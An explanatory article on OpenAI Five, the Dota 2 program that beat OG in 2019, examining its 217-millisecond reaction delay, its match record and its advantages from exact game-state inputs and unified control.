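# OpenAI Five's reaction delay and its remaining advantages over human Dota 2 players

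## Dota 2, OpenAI Five and its matches against professionals

OpenAI Five was a program that played the video game Dota 2 as a full team of five. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, trained it from June 2018 to April 2019, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first time an AI system defeated the world champions of an esport. The program reacted to events at roughly human speed, but it had advantages no human player can have. It received the game as a list of numbers instead of looking at a screen, and copies of one trained network controlled all five characters.

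### The game

Valve, an American games company, released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own spells. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march out of both bases along three paths, called lanes, and attack any enemies they meet. Towers guard each lane. Players number them in tiers from the outside in, so a tier 1 tower falls first and a tier 3 tower stands at the edge of the base. Behind the tier 3 tower are the barracks, and a team that destroys them gets stronger creeps in that lane for the rest of the game.

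Players earn gold by killing creeps and heroes and by destroying buildings, and they spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. Heroes also gain experience, which improves their spells. A hero who struggles to kill a single creep in the first minutes may kill a whole group with one spell by the end of the game, so an early lead tends to grow. Kills alone are a poor measure of who is ahead because, as PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* explains, killing a rich and important hero yields more gold than killing a weak "support" hero, and much of a team's gold comes from other sources.

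After casting a spell, a hero must wait out a cooldown before casting it again, which can take a minute or more for the strongest spells. When most of the ten heroes fight in one place, the outcome depends on which spells are ready, who is in range, and who gets stunned before acting. A dead hero is out of play for a time that grows as the game goes on, unless the player pays gold to return immediately (a "buyback"). A ten-second fight late in a forty-minute game can decide it, because if a team loses three heroes, the two survivors have to defend the base alone while the winners can destroy towers and barracks, which never come back.

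Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and the fog of war hides the rest. A team has map control when it can move, see and collect gold safely over more of the map than its opponent can. Towers matter to map control because they provide both sight and shelter. OpenAI (2018) noted that grouping up to attack towers takes time that the heroes could have spent collecting gold, so a team has to give up some gold now for a better position later.

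Before play begins, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a draft. The full game offered 117 heroes at the time, and OpenAI Five's final version could play 17 of them.

### How OpenAI Five played and learned

The Dota 2 engine updates the game 30 times a second, so each update, or frame, lasts about 33 milliseconds. OpenAI Five observed and acted on every fourth frame, an interval of about 133 milliseconds called a timestep. A 45-minute game contains roughly 20,000 timesteps, whereas a game of chess usually lasts about 80 moves.

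At each timestep the program received about 16,000 numbers and categories describing the visible game, such as the position and health of every unit in sight and the cooldown of every known spell. These came from Valve's Bot API, an interface through which software reads the game state and issues orders without a screen, mouse or keyboard. The program received at once everything its team could see, while a person has to move the camera and click to find it. Berner and colleagues explain that the interface does not reveal units in the fog of war, so The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) was wrong to report that the program could see the whole map.

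OpenAI Five chose its actions using a policy, a function from the history of observations to a probability for each available action. OpenAI implemented the policy as a neural network with about 159 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Most of these were in an LSTM, a kind of network that has a memory because it carries an internal state from one timestep to the next. Without memory, the policy would have to choose each action from the current observation alone, a serious handicap in a game where enemies disappear into fog and plans take minutes. Five copies of the policy played together, one per hero. They had identical parameters but separate memories, and an extra input identified the hero each copy controlled.

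The policy learned by self-play, starting from random parameters and without human games to imitate. In 80% of training games the newest version played against itself, and in the other 20% it played older versions. The older opponents helped prevent what OpenAI calls strategy collapse, where an agent needs only a narrow set of tricks to beat its latest self and forgets how to handle anything else. After each batch of play, a standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, made actions more likely if they had turned out better than the network predicted and less likely if they had turned out worse, while limiting how much each update could change the policy. OpenAI reported that an early version's heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games, were collecting gold in the lanes after several hours, and followed basic human strategies after several days.

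Winning is a thin signal to learn from when it arrives once every 20,000 timesteps. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which pays out along the way for things that players generally agree are good. A win earned 5 points, a tier 3 tower 4.5 and a barracks 6; each unit of gold earned 0.006, and a hero's death cost 1. Three adjustments followed:

- The system subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense.
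- It multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. Late-game events produce far more reward in total, and without this correction they would have swamped the lessons of the opening. A tower destroyed at 30 minutes counted for about a fifth of its face value.
- A training setting, team spirit, fixed how much of each hero's reward the whole team shared.

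It is hard to say how much of OpenAI Five's skill came from this hand-made scoring. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses, and the policy still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more play. The experiment stopped far short of professional level. Fixed rules, rather than the learned policy, bought the items, chose which spells to improve, and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

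OpenAI Five's training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but because of restarts and reversals it included about 180 days of actual training. By its match with OG, the program had played about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019). Valve kept changing the game during the run, and OpenAI kept enlarging the network and its inputs, so the engineers developed ways to carry the old parameters over into each new version. They did this more than twenty times.

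### The record against strong teams

OpenAI tested the program against good human teams throughout the run. The table shows the games that Berner and colleagues list from August 2018 on, with durations in minutes and seconds.

| Date | Opponent | Occasion | Results for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and ex-professionals | Benchmark (public) | Win 21:38, win 24:56, loss 35:47 |
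| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | Win 17:00, loss 48:46, loss 38:55 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | The International (public) | Loss 52:29 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | The International (public) | Loss 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | Win 48:57, win 48:16, win 31:33 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | Win 24:29, win 25:08, win 27:36, win 25:30 |
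| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | Win 17:11, win 31:33, win 28:16 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Finals (public) | Win 38:18, win 20:51 |

OpenAI estimated that the Benchmark opponents were in the 99.95th percentile of players. Four of the five had played professionally, but they were not an active professional team. They won only the third game, for which the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for OpenAI Five. Over the rest of that month, OpenAI Five won one game and lost four against established teams and star players. From October 2018 to April 2019, it won twelve games and lost none.

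Every game OpenAI Five won in August 2018 took less than 25 minutes, and every game it lost took more than 35. This fits Berner and colleagues' description of the program's early style, which favoured large group fights over saving up resources. If the fights went well, the game ended quickly, but if the other team avoided them, the program fell behind and could not recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) estimates that the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both exhibition games it played at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI blamed the defeat by paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, on high-level strategic pushes by the human players. Six weeks later the program could win long games too, beating Team Lithium in two games of more than 48 minutes each.

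OpenAI attributed the turnaround mainly to training with eight times as much compute as it had used for the August program. The April 2019 program won 99.9% of its games against the August one, although OpenAI concedes that the comparison favors the newer program, since they played on a version of Dota 2 that the older one had never trained on.

The twelve wins may not be equal tests, because ten took place in private and the rules for choosing heroes varied. Some games used preset line-ups, and in two games against SG Esports both teams played the same heroes. Accounts also differ on the number of games. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, repeats OpenAI's announcement at the event that each private series ended 2–0, while the later technical account lists three or four games per opponent. The additional games were also wins, so the discrepancy does not weaken the record. The private games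 still matter, because the two games against OG would be weak evidence alone. A team with even odds in each game would win both one time in four.

### The two games against OG

OG had won The International in August 2018, days after OpenAI Five lost there. In his speech opening the Finals, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called OG "simply on another level relative to other teams we've played" (Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*). That overstated the team's form that April. OG had taken a long break after the championship, and Irpan found them 11th in the rating that GosuGamers computes from tournament results. Dot Esports put them 27th in the Dota Pro Circuit, the season's official ranking, where a long absence sets a team back heavily. OG held the title of world champions, but they were not necessarily the strongest team in the world when they played OpenAI Five. Irpan did not think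 the ranking mattered much, since in earlier projects the step from semi-professional to professional strength had mostly been a matter of more training. He saw no reason why the program could not beat Team Secret, for example, with enough training. That is a guess, since OpenAI Five had lost to Team Secret by two games to one in August 2018 and the list of its major matches shows no rematch.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unorthodox line-up for the first game to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and randomness. The plan seemed to work for a while. OpenAI Five took the first kill almost at once, but at about five minutes OG killed three of its heroes in close succession. By 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16 and had just destroyed a tier 1 tower, The Register reported. OG's players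 asked the program through the game's chat to estimate its chances of winning.

A reply of above 95% came within a minute. In that time, OpenAI Five turned a team fight in its favor, killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its own heroes in the middle lane. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), OG lost their tier 2 and tier 3 towers and both barracks in that lane less than two minutes after the announcement. They held out until 38:18.

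The announcement baffled the commentators. The number came from a small extra network that OpenAI had trained to predict the winner from the LSTM's internal state. Its training data were self-play games, so "95%" is best understood as the chance of winning from such a position when copies of the program play both sides, not the chance of beating OG. Berner and colleagues also tested a second agent, trained from scratch after the Finals, on the same game, and its predictions converged on nearly the same curve. They describe the 18-minute fight as taking the game "from good to great" for OpenAI Five, so by the program's own estimate it was already ahead when the kill score favoured OG. Johan Sundstein, who plays for OG as N0tail, said afterwards, "I thought we had game one for sure."

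The second game, which N0tail called "rough", lasted only 20 minutes and 51 seconds. OpenAI Five started more quietly, then began killing OG's heroes one at a time, and its lead in gold and kills grew until the game ended.

OpenAI Five could respond to an event in 217 milliseconds on average, against about 250 for a person in a laboratory test, so its reflexes do not obviously explain its results. A program without that delay could have been several times faster. Even with the delay, OpenAI Five had abilities that no human player has, which are its residual advantages. It received exact values for everything in its team's sight at every timestep, one policy controlled all five heroes, and it could not get tired or rattled after losing a fight. This raises the question of whether these advantages decided the games against OG or the program had simply become better at Dota.

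## The reaction delay: how it worked and how human it was

OpenAI Five's reaction delay averaged 217 milliseconds because the program observed the game only on every fourth frame, and each action took effect one timestep after the observation it was based on. A person takes about as long to press a button when a light comes on. But a Dota player usually has to notice an event among many others, recognize it and choose a response, so OpenAI Five probably still reacted faster than humans in an actual game.

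### From event to action

Suppose frames 1 to 4 make up one timestep, and an enemy hero walks out of the fog of war on one of them. OpenAI Five receives its observation at frame 4, so it first sees the hero then, whichever frame the hero appeared on. "It's like playing with your eyes closed and opening them every four frames," Brockman said in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018).

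The network then has to turn the observation into an action. OpenAI could have stopped the game during this computation, but Berner and colleagues describe a system in which the game engine keeps running. Frames 5 to 8 go by while the network works on the observation from frame 4, and the resulting action can take effect on frame 9 at the earliest. An event on frame k therefore gets its first response 9 − k frames later:

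| Frame of the event | Wait for the observation | From observation to action | Reaction delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 frames | 5 frames | 8 frames (267 ms) |
| 2 | 2 frames | 5 frames | 7 frames (233 ms) |
| 3 | 1 frame | 5 frames | 6 frames (200 ms) |
| 4 | 0 frames | 5 frames | 5 frames (167 ms) |

Events in the game do not follow the program's schedule, so all four cases are about equally likely. The average is 6.5 frames, or 217 milliseconds. It consists of 1.5 frames of waiting for the next observation, 4 frames of computing time, and 1 more frame before the action takes effect. For a program that observes every n frames and applies its actions m timesteps late, the general formula is:

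average delay in frames = (n − 1)/2 + mn + 1

OpenAI Five had n = 4 and m = 1, so the middle term accounts for more than 60% of its delay. With this term, the program still received an observation and could act every 133 milliseconds, but each action was based on a slightly older state of the game. Irpan guessed at something like this after watching the Finals. He supposed that the program processed its input as fast as before, with a fixed delay between choosing an action and executing it. He pointed out that such a program could still detect changes that are visible for only a fraction of a second.

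OpenAI also let the policy time its actions more finely by choosing which of the four frames in a timestep each action took effect on. Berner and colleagues found that the policy did not learn to use this option, and that it played better when every action took effect at the start of the timestep. In June 2018, OpenAI had described frame-perfect timing as trivial for the program, but if the final version always acted at the start of a timestep, its actions could take effect on only one frame in four.

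### How the delay grew

OpenAI published four figures for the average delay of its Dota programs:

| Date | Program | Average delay | In frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | One-on-one bot, which controlled a single hero against a single opponent | 67 ms | 2 |
| June 2018 | OpenAI Five as first announced | 80 ms | about 2.5 |
| July 2018 | OpenAI Five before the Benchmark | 200 ms | 6 |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five at the Finals | 217 ms | 6.5 |

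Brockman explained to The Register where the 80 milliseconds came from. On average, the program observed an event 1.5 frames after it happened and could respond on the next frame. That makes 2.5 frames, or 82.5 milliseconds with a frame rounded to 33 milliseconds. In the formula above, n = 4 and m = 0, so the program observed as often as the final version did but responded after 1 to 4 frames instead of 5 to 8.

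Setting m to 1 adds exactly one timestep and gives 217 milliseconds. OpenAI therefore probably slowed the program in July 2018 by introducing the one-timestep offset, and "200" was probably a rounded figure for the delay it later gave as 217. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since OpenAI announced the change without explaining how it made it. The one-on-one bot's 67 milliseconds would also fit the formula if that bot observed every third frame (n = 3, m = 0), but this is more of a guess.

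The Register (2018), writing during The International, reported that OpenAI slowed its program down to give human players a chance. But Berner and colleagues give two reasons for observing only every fourth frame, which were that it made the game run faster and that it brought the program's reactions closer to the human scale. They give only efficiency as the reason for the offset, which lets the game engine and the network work at the same time instead of waiting for each other. They describe the lost reaction time as a penalty they accepted in exchange.

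If the offset is what raised the program's delay from 80 to about 200 milliseconds, most of its human-like delay came from a design choice that also saved computing power. This suggests that the 217-millisecond figure resulted from a convenient design rather than from OpenAI matching it to measurements of human players, though opponents faced the same delay either way. The design also allowed only coarse adjustments, since an offset of two timesteps would have produced an average delay of 350 milliseconds.

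### The comparison with people

Berner and colleagues compare OpenAI Five with a laboratory figure of 250 milliseconds for human reaction time, only one frame longer than the program's average. OpenAI Five reacted faster than that when an event fell on the second, third or fourth frame of a timestep, and slower when it fell on the first.

The 250 milliseconds describe what psychologists call a simple reaction. A person in a quiet room waits for one known signal and gives one known response. In a choice reaction, there are several possible signals and each needs a different response, which takes longer. A common approximation, known as Hick's law, is

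T = a + b log₂(N + 1)

where T is the average reaction time, N is the number of equally likely signals, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the task. Going from one possible signal to three adds b to the reaction time, and going from three to seven adds b again. Practice makes b smaller, and professional Dota players have had a great deal of practice. They still have to tell a dangerous hero from a harmless one and pick the right spell or item in reply.

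Nothing in OpenAI Five's design corresponds to b. It chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at an average timestep, depending on the hero, and responded one timestep after the observation whether the choice was easy or hard. People also tend to make more mistakes when they hurry, but a policy that always gets the same computing time doesn't need to trade accuracy for speed.

Berner and colleagues concede that 250 milliseconds is probably too low for a person in the middle of a Dota game, and they say that reliable data on professional players' reaction times are hard to find. Professionals may react faster than the typical person in a laboratory, which would reduce the program's advantage. The size of that advantage is hard to estimate without measuring how quickly professionals respond to Dota events. It still seems fairly clear that the program was faster, because its 217 milliseconds already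 include everything from the event to the order, while a fair comparison would have to add time for recognition, choice and aiming to the human figure.

The OpenAI team did not claim to have removed this advantage. In a Reddit Q&A during the Arena, the public online event that followed the Finals, one player asked whether the team had considered the time people lose by moving a mouse, having only so many fingers and looking at only one part of the screen. Team member nadipity replied that it was difficult to translate a number of fingers into milliseconds of delay, and that OpenAI was not necessarily aiming for an exactly even playing field.

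Comparing averages also leaves out how much reactions vary. OpenAI Five's delay depended only on which frame of the timestep an event fell on, so it always lay between 167 and 267 milliseconds. That range stayed the same throughout the game, whether the event was an ambush or a creep walking down a lane. A person's reaction time has no upper limit. A player who is looking at another part of the map when an enemy appears may take a second to respond or not respond at all.

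In nadipity's thread, a player writing as Decency gave the example of Lion, a hero in OpenAI Five's pool. Lion can jump next to an enemy and stun them, but his stun takes 0.3 seconds to cast. In that time, the enemy can save themselves by activating a Black King Bar, an item that makes a hero immune to most spells for a short time. Decency argued that even a person whose best reaction time is below 0.3 seconds cannot count on doing this every time, because human reaction times vary.

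A 0.3-second wind-up lasts nine frames, and OpenAI Five's slowest possible response takes eight. If its policy had learned the right response, the program would always react in time, even if Lion began the spell on the frame he arrived. A person with an average reaction time of 250 milliseconds has 50 milliseconds to spare on average, but only if they are already expecting the jump and have a finger on the right key.

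### Heroes disabled on arrival

The longest-running argument about OpenAI Five's reactions was over how quickly it disabled heroes who started fights. Many team fights in Dota begin when one hero, the initiator, uses an item to "blink", or teleport a short distance instantly, into the enemy team and casts a powerful spell before they can scatter. The enemies' best reply is to disable the initiator first, for example with a hex, which turns a hero into a harmless animal for a few seconds. Human opponents usually leave the initiator enough time to act, but some viewers felt that OpenAI Five left none.

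One of them complained in a Reddit thread on the OpenAI Five Benchmark in August 2018 that the program would hex a threat that came into view before a trained human could have processed what had happened. The program's announced delay was already 200 milliseconds at the time. During the Arena in April 2019, a player asked whether OpenAI planned to slow the program enough to stop it from instantly disabling initiators, and whether those plays really took 200 milliseconds.

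nadipity answered that the cause was less pure reaction time than the program's lack of surprise. To make its responses more human-like, OpenAI would have had to vary the delay, with a longer one for plays that came from out of sight or that a person would not have expected. nadipity added that when a human and the program race to do the same expected thing, such as picking up a bounty rune (a bonus that appears on the map at fixed times), the human almost always wins.

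These two observations are consistent. A person waiting for a rune knows when and where it will appear, so they can time their click in advance and hardly need to react. OpenAI Five has to wait for an observation that contains the rune, and then at least five more frames pass before its order takes effect. Here, 217 milliseconds is a real handicap. When a hero blinks in from the fog, the person can't prepare and needs extra time to understand what has happened, while the program's delay stays the same.

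The plays that viewers found suspicious are also possible with the stated delay. If an initiator's spell has a 0.3-second wind-up, as Decency said Lion's does, and OpenAI Five responds with an instant disabling spell, the disable lands one to four frames before the initiator's spell goes off. To spectators, the initiator seems to have been helpless from the moment of arrival. If the initiator's spell has no wind-up and the player casts it immediately after the blink, OpenAI Five cannot respond in time.

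So there is no need to suppose that OpenAI understated the delay, but that doesn't verify it. The viewer described an impression and put a question mark after "hexed", and nadipity offered an explanation. Neither gave a frame count for a particular play. OpenAI later released downloadable replays of its games against OG, so anyone with the right version of the game could in principle count the frames between a blink and the program's response.

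A similar dispute concerned healing. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, MoonMeander, one of the human players at the Benchmark, said he was about to kill a Lion when the enemy courier delivered a healing salve at the "frame-perfect" moment, and Lion used it instantly. "No way a human could have done that," he said. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a courier's arrival is easy to foresee and a player watching it could have been ready to press the key, though that would still be hard for a person in the middle of a fight. The quick reaction made little difference in this case, since MoonMeander's teammate Fogged killed the Lion soon afterwards.

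### Anticipation and judgment

A reaction delay only matters for events that the program could not predict. If a policy can predict from the current state what is likely to happen in the next second, it can choose an action now that will be right when it takes effect. Training would have favored this kind of prediction in OpenAI Five, because the fixed lag between observation and action was present during training, and an action that suited the state one timestep ago but not the present one would earn less reward.

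Some evidence suggests that the network could predict events much further ahead than its own delay. For the August 2018 version, OpenAI trained an additional output to predict where a hero would be in six seconds, about 28 times the average delay. The announcement shows a video of these predictions for one hero, Sven, but does not give their accuracy. A delay of a fifth of a second also makes no difference to plans made a minute or more ahead. Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI wrote in nadipity's thread that the program committed to attacking particular towers 60 to 90 seconds in advance, which he called a preliminary assessment.

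The delay also has little effect on the program's advantage in decisions that take people several seconds. Fogged told PC Gamer that when two human teams meet, they often stop to wonder which side is stronger, but OpenAI Five "would just instantly know" and attack. Its access to exact readings of health and range helped it judge this. Suppose a human team needs two seconds to agree to a fight, while the program needs only its reaction delay. Raising that delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds would cut the program's lead from 1.92 to 1.8 seconds, or about 6%. The two seconds are an invented figure, but any similar figure leads to the same conclusion. An artificial delay can correct for the time people take to see and move, but to correct for the time they spend thinking, it would have to be far longer and vary with the difficulty of the decision.

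### Whether the slower program played differently

When OpenAI raised the program's reaction delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds in July 2018, it reported seeing no evidence that gameplay changed. It explained this by saying that the program's strength came "more from teamwork and coordination than reflexes". If that is right, the delay was never very important to OpenAI Five's success, and the argument over whether it should have been 200 or 300 milliseconds matters little.

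However, the statement is an informal observation by the program's developers, not the result of an ablation. They did not say how many games they had watched or what they had looked for. They also did not give a win rate for the slower program against the faster one, which would have been the most direct measure. A program can also become weaker without changing its visible style. OpenAI announced the new delay together with several other changes: a choice of 18 heroes instead of five fixed ones, the use of wards (items that reveal part of the map), and fights with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. These changes would have made it difficult to see the effect of the delay alone.

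A proper test would train two copies of the program in the same way, one with each delay, and have them play each other many times. OpenAI ran similar small experiments on other parts of its system, such as the size of its training batches and the setting for team spirit, but Berner and colleagues do not report one for the reaction delay. Even that test would only show how much 120 milliseconds matter between two programs, and people wanted to know how much they mattered against human professionals.

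Other observations make OpenAI's explanation plausible. One is that fast reactions did not automatically make the program good at tasks that depend on timing. A hero earns gold from a creep by landing the killing blow, which players call last-hitting, and an attack made slightly too early or too late earns nothing. In June 2018, when the average delay was 80 milliseconds, the professional commentator Blitz put OpenAI Five's last-hitting at around the median for Dota players, according to OpenAI. The same version won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in the 99th percentile, so its strength lay in something other than last-hitting.

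The delay also stayed nearly constant while the results improved. The version that lost four of its five games against strong professional opposition in August 2018 had an announced delay of 200 milliseconds, and the version that beat OG had a delay of 217 milliseconds. Faster reactions therefore cannot explain the improvement. The program's reaction speed could still have been part of what it needed to win, because a fixed advantage may decide a close game once the rest of the play is good enough.

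The choice of game also limited how much reflexes could help. FakePsyho, another OpenAI team member who answered questions in nadipity's thread, said one reason for choosing Dota 2 was that reflexes and fine control are secondary skills in it, which makes the contest between people and machines fairer. OpenAI had said in June 2018 that differences in reaction time mattered most in one-on-one play, where its earlier bot had responded in 67 milliseconds. With only two heroes in a lane, teamwork and planning matter less, so quick reactions matter more.

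Spectators' impressions of the program are a poor guide to its delay. Irpan thought its reactions in the Finals were more believable than before, closer to those of "a player with really good mechanics" than to something superhuman, and he was unsure whether OpenAI had added extra delay. By OpenAI's figures, the average delay had hardly changed since the summer of 2018, when viewers of the Benchmark were complaining about instant hexes. The later program's reactions may have seemed more believable because of the way it played, the situations it got into, or people getting used to it.

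### Actions per minute

Actions per minute are a separate measure from reaction time. OpenAI Five could issue one action per hero at each timestep, or 7.5 per second, for a maximum of 450 per minute. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that it averaged 150 to 170 per minute, just over a third of the maximum. OpenAI did not publish an updated average for the version that played OG.

Professional players of StarCraft, a strategy game in which each player commands a whole army, average 150 to 300 actions per minute, according to *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018). By that standard, OpenAI Five was at the low end of the human range. A high rate is also less useful in Dota than in StarCraft. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, argued that a StarCraft program can use thousands of actions per minute to control many units at once with superhuman skill, whereas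 a Dota player controls a single hero, which can gain only so much from extra orders. Berner and colleagues make the same distinction, and treat reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota. OpenAI kept to one unit per hero partly by excluding items that let a player control several.

OpenAI had made a similar claim about its one-on-one bot in 2017. TechRadar's *Now AI is beating humans at Dota 2 as well* reported that the bot's makers said it was no better than an average human player in actions per minute, and that its success came from its choices.

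OpenAI Five and a human player with the same average action rate did not necessarily get the same use out of their actions. People often click several times to give the same movement order, and some of their effort goes into selecting things and moving the camera. Each of OpenAI Five's actions was a complete order with its target already specified. An average over a whole game also includes long stretches of walking and waiting. In a fight, the only limit on the action rate was the general ceiling of 450 per minute, so each hero could receive up to 75 orders in ten seconds, each based on an observation taken five frames earlier.

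## Exact game state and error-free control

OpenAI Five played through the Bot API, so it did not have to search a screen for information or use a mouse and keyboard to act on it. OpenAI believed this had little effect on the comparison with human players. Some Dota players thought it explained much of the program's success.

Some people who complained that the program could see everything thought it could see units in the fog of war, which would have been cheating. Others meant that it received permitted information sooner or more exactly than a person could. OpenAI admitted that the program got its information sooner, and the published list of inputs shows that it got exact values. Whether it ever received hidden information is less clear, because one set of inputs from the summer of 2018 remains unexplained.

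### What the network received

Berner and colleagues publish the full list of OpenAI Five's inputs. Most describe units, with room for up to 189: 5 heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier for each team, plus 15 neutral creeps.

| Part of the game | How much of it | Some of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Units of all kinds | 189 | Position, direction, speed, attack damage, health at each of the last 16 timesteps |
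| Heroes | 10 | Level, mana (the energy that spells use up), magic resistance, time since last seen |
| Temporary effects on a unit | 10 per hero, 2 per other unit | Name, remaining duration |
| Items | 16 per hero | Name, charges left, cooldown |
| Spells | 6 per hero | Name, level, cooldown, whether the hero can cast it now |
| Whole map | 10 by 10 tiles | Share of the tile in view, creeps, wards and enemy heroes |
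| Area around the hero | 8 by 8 tiles | Terrain, creeps, spells affecting the ground |

Sixteen timesteps cover about two seconds, so the network could distinguish a hero who was losing health quickly from one who merely had low health. It also received the time until certain projectiles would hit their targets. When an enemy hero walked into the fog, the network kept receiving the hero's last visible values and the time since the hero disappeared, both of which a human player has to remember.

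If more units of one kind were in view than the list had room for, the network received only those closest to its team's heroes. OpenAI also rescaled every number before the network used it, by subtracting that input's average, dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies) and capping the result at five standard deviations from the average. This lost nothing that matters for ordinary values, but every value above the cap reached the network as the same high number.

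### Finding the same facts on a screen

A human player sees one part of the map in detail and the rest only as symbols on a small map in the corner. The player must click on a unit to see its exact health, items or temporary effects. Brockman told The Register that map awareness is a basic skill for people, who can scroll around, glance at the small map and jump to particular units with a key.

A human player can look up each fact separately, but not all of them at once. If checking one enemy hero takes half a second, which is a guess, checking all five takes 2.5 seconds. OpenAI Five would receive 18 complete observations in that time. In a fight, a player usually has to skip the check and rely on an impression of what the enemies had at the last one.

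The Radiant team, whose base is in the lower left corner of the map, wins more often than the Dire team in the upper right. Players often blame the camera, which looks at the ground from an angle and so lets them see further towards the top of the screen than towards the bottom. OpenAI Five has no camera, but in nadipity's thread the OpenAI team member suchenzang reported that it also won about 5% more often as Radiant. FakePsyho gave a similar figure, a win rate of 55–56% when both teams had the same randomly chosen heroes. This is weak evidence that the camera isn't the only cause of Radiant's advantage.

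So the map can produce an advantage of that size without any camera. This doesn't show that the camera makes no difference to people, as one player concluded. nadipity pointed out that the program's preference for one side may have different causes from the human one. An uneven view is also a much smaller handicap than having to move a camera at all.

### Whether it saw anything hidden

Valve's interface did not let OpenAI Five see through the fog, and some of the inputs suggest that OpenAI was careful to limit the information the program received. The network received its own team's gold but not the enemy's. For Roshan, who comes back at an unpredictable time after each death, it received the earliest and latest possible times of his return and whether he was definitely alive or definitely dead, all of which a careful human player could work out.

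Berner and colleagues mark four inputs that people could not see directly: the time since a unit last attacked, the number of melee creeps attacking it, whether it was attacking the program's own hero, and the levels of a hero's spells. OpenAI wrote scripts to estimate these from what was visible. A person could in principle make the same estimates, so these inputs are not hidden information, but the scripts made them for every unit at every timestep so the network did not have to.

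Enemy cooldowns may have given the network information that human players lacked. The list includes a cooldown time for the spells and items of all ten heroes and does not mark it as an estimate. Human players normally get no countdown for an enemy's spells. They have to notice the cast and keep track of the time themselves, and knowing that an enemy has just used their best spell is a large part of deciding when to fight. Berner and colleagues do not explain what the network received for enemies. If it was a timer that started when the team saw the cast, it only replaced what people do from memory. If the interface supplied the true value even after a cast in the fog, the network had information that its opponents could not get, and OpenAI's assurance that everything available to the model was also available to a human would be wrong on this point.

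The other doubt comes from the training history. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI removed some "cheating" observations (their quotation marks) on 18 August 2018, but they never say what these were. Elsewhere they use the same word for seeing anything a human player could not, and say that the interface prevents it, with a qualification in an appendix. The appendix describes several mishaps in training but nothing of this kind. Most likely, OpenAI had accidentally been giving the network hidden information and then noticed. A few days after the update, OpenAI described another part of it, the change from five invulnerable couriers to a single one that enemies could kill, but did not mention any observations.

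If this explanation is right, Brockman's statement earlier that summer that the program saw what a human is allowed to see was not strictly true. The program played the Benchmark and its three games against Team Secret before the observations were removed, so its three wins against strong players that August may have had some illegitimate help. Its two losses at The International came after the removal, but they don't show how much the observations had helped, because the opponents were stronger and the courier rule had also changed. All twelve wins from October 2018 on, including the two against OG, also came after the removal.

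### Judging whether a spell will kill

Exact values matter most when a decision depends on a small difference. Suppose an enemy hero has 470 of 1,800 health left and a magic resistance of 25%, and a hero on the other team has a spell that does 600 magic damage. The numbers are invented. The damage that gets through is

600 × (1 − 0.25) = 450

so the enemy survives with 20 health and may escape while the spell is on cooldown. Now suppose the attacker can also land an ordinary blow for 60 damage, and the enemy's physical resistance is 30%. That adds 60 × 0.7 = 42, and the enemy dies. The attacker should therefore cast the spell only if they are also close enough to strike.

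If an enemy has 26.1% of their health left and a spell would remove 25%, a human player sees only a health bar that is about a quarter full. On a bar 100 pixels long, the difference is about one pixel. The player could click on the enemy, read the exact number and work out the spell's damage, but there is rarely time for that in a fight. Experienced players know roughly what their spells do and leave a margin for error, so they sometimes pass up a kill or cast a second spell they did not need.

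OpenAI Five received the enemy's health, both resistances, the attacker's ordinary damage and the exact distance between the two heroes as numbers. The Register noted that this lets the program calculate the precise range of its attacks, which people cannot do. In nadipity's thread, Decency objected that adding up the exact damage of three spells and an attack was just "out-mathing" a human and had nothing to do with tactics.

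However, the inputs for a spell do not include its damage. The network had to learn from experience how much damage each spell did at each level and which casts tend to pay off in which situations. Nothing in it carried out the multiplication above as a separate step. With so much practice and such clean inputs, its judgment may have come very close to the exact answer, but Decency's description of an explicit calculation is a guess.

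The same caution applies to a play from the Finals that The Game Haus offers as an example of numerical precision. It reports that OpenAI Five's Crystal Maiden, surrounded and with less than 10% of her health, still cast her strongest spell, and her team got three kills for one death in the fight. Berner and colleagues also say that the program seemed to have a finely tuned sense of when an attack with a weakened hero was worth the risk. Exact health values must have helped with such decisions, but so would a good read of the whole fight. Crystal Maiden's teammates, for example, were already on their way.

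### Last-hitting

Last-hitting helps show how much exact numbers matter, because the skill seems to favor a program that has them. OpenAI Five received both a creep's health and its own hero's attack damage as numbers, while a person has to judge the creep's health from a short bar. Even so, in June 2018 OpenAI called the program weak at last-hitting, and Blitz rated its last-hitting about median.

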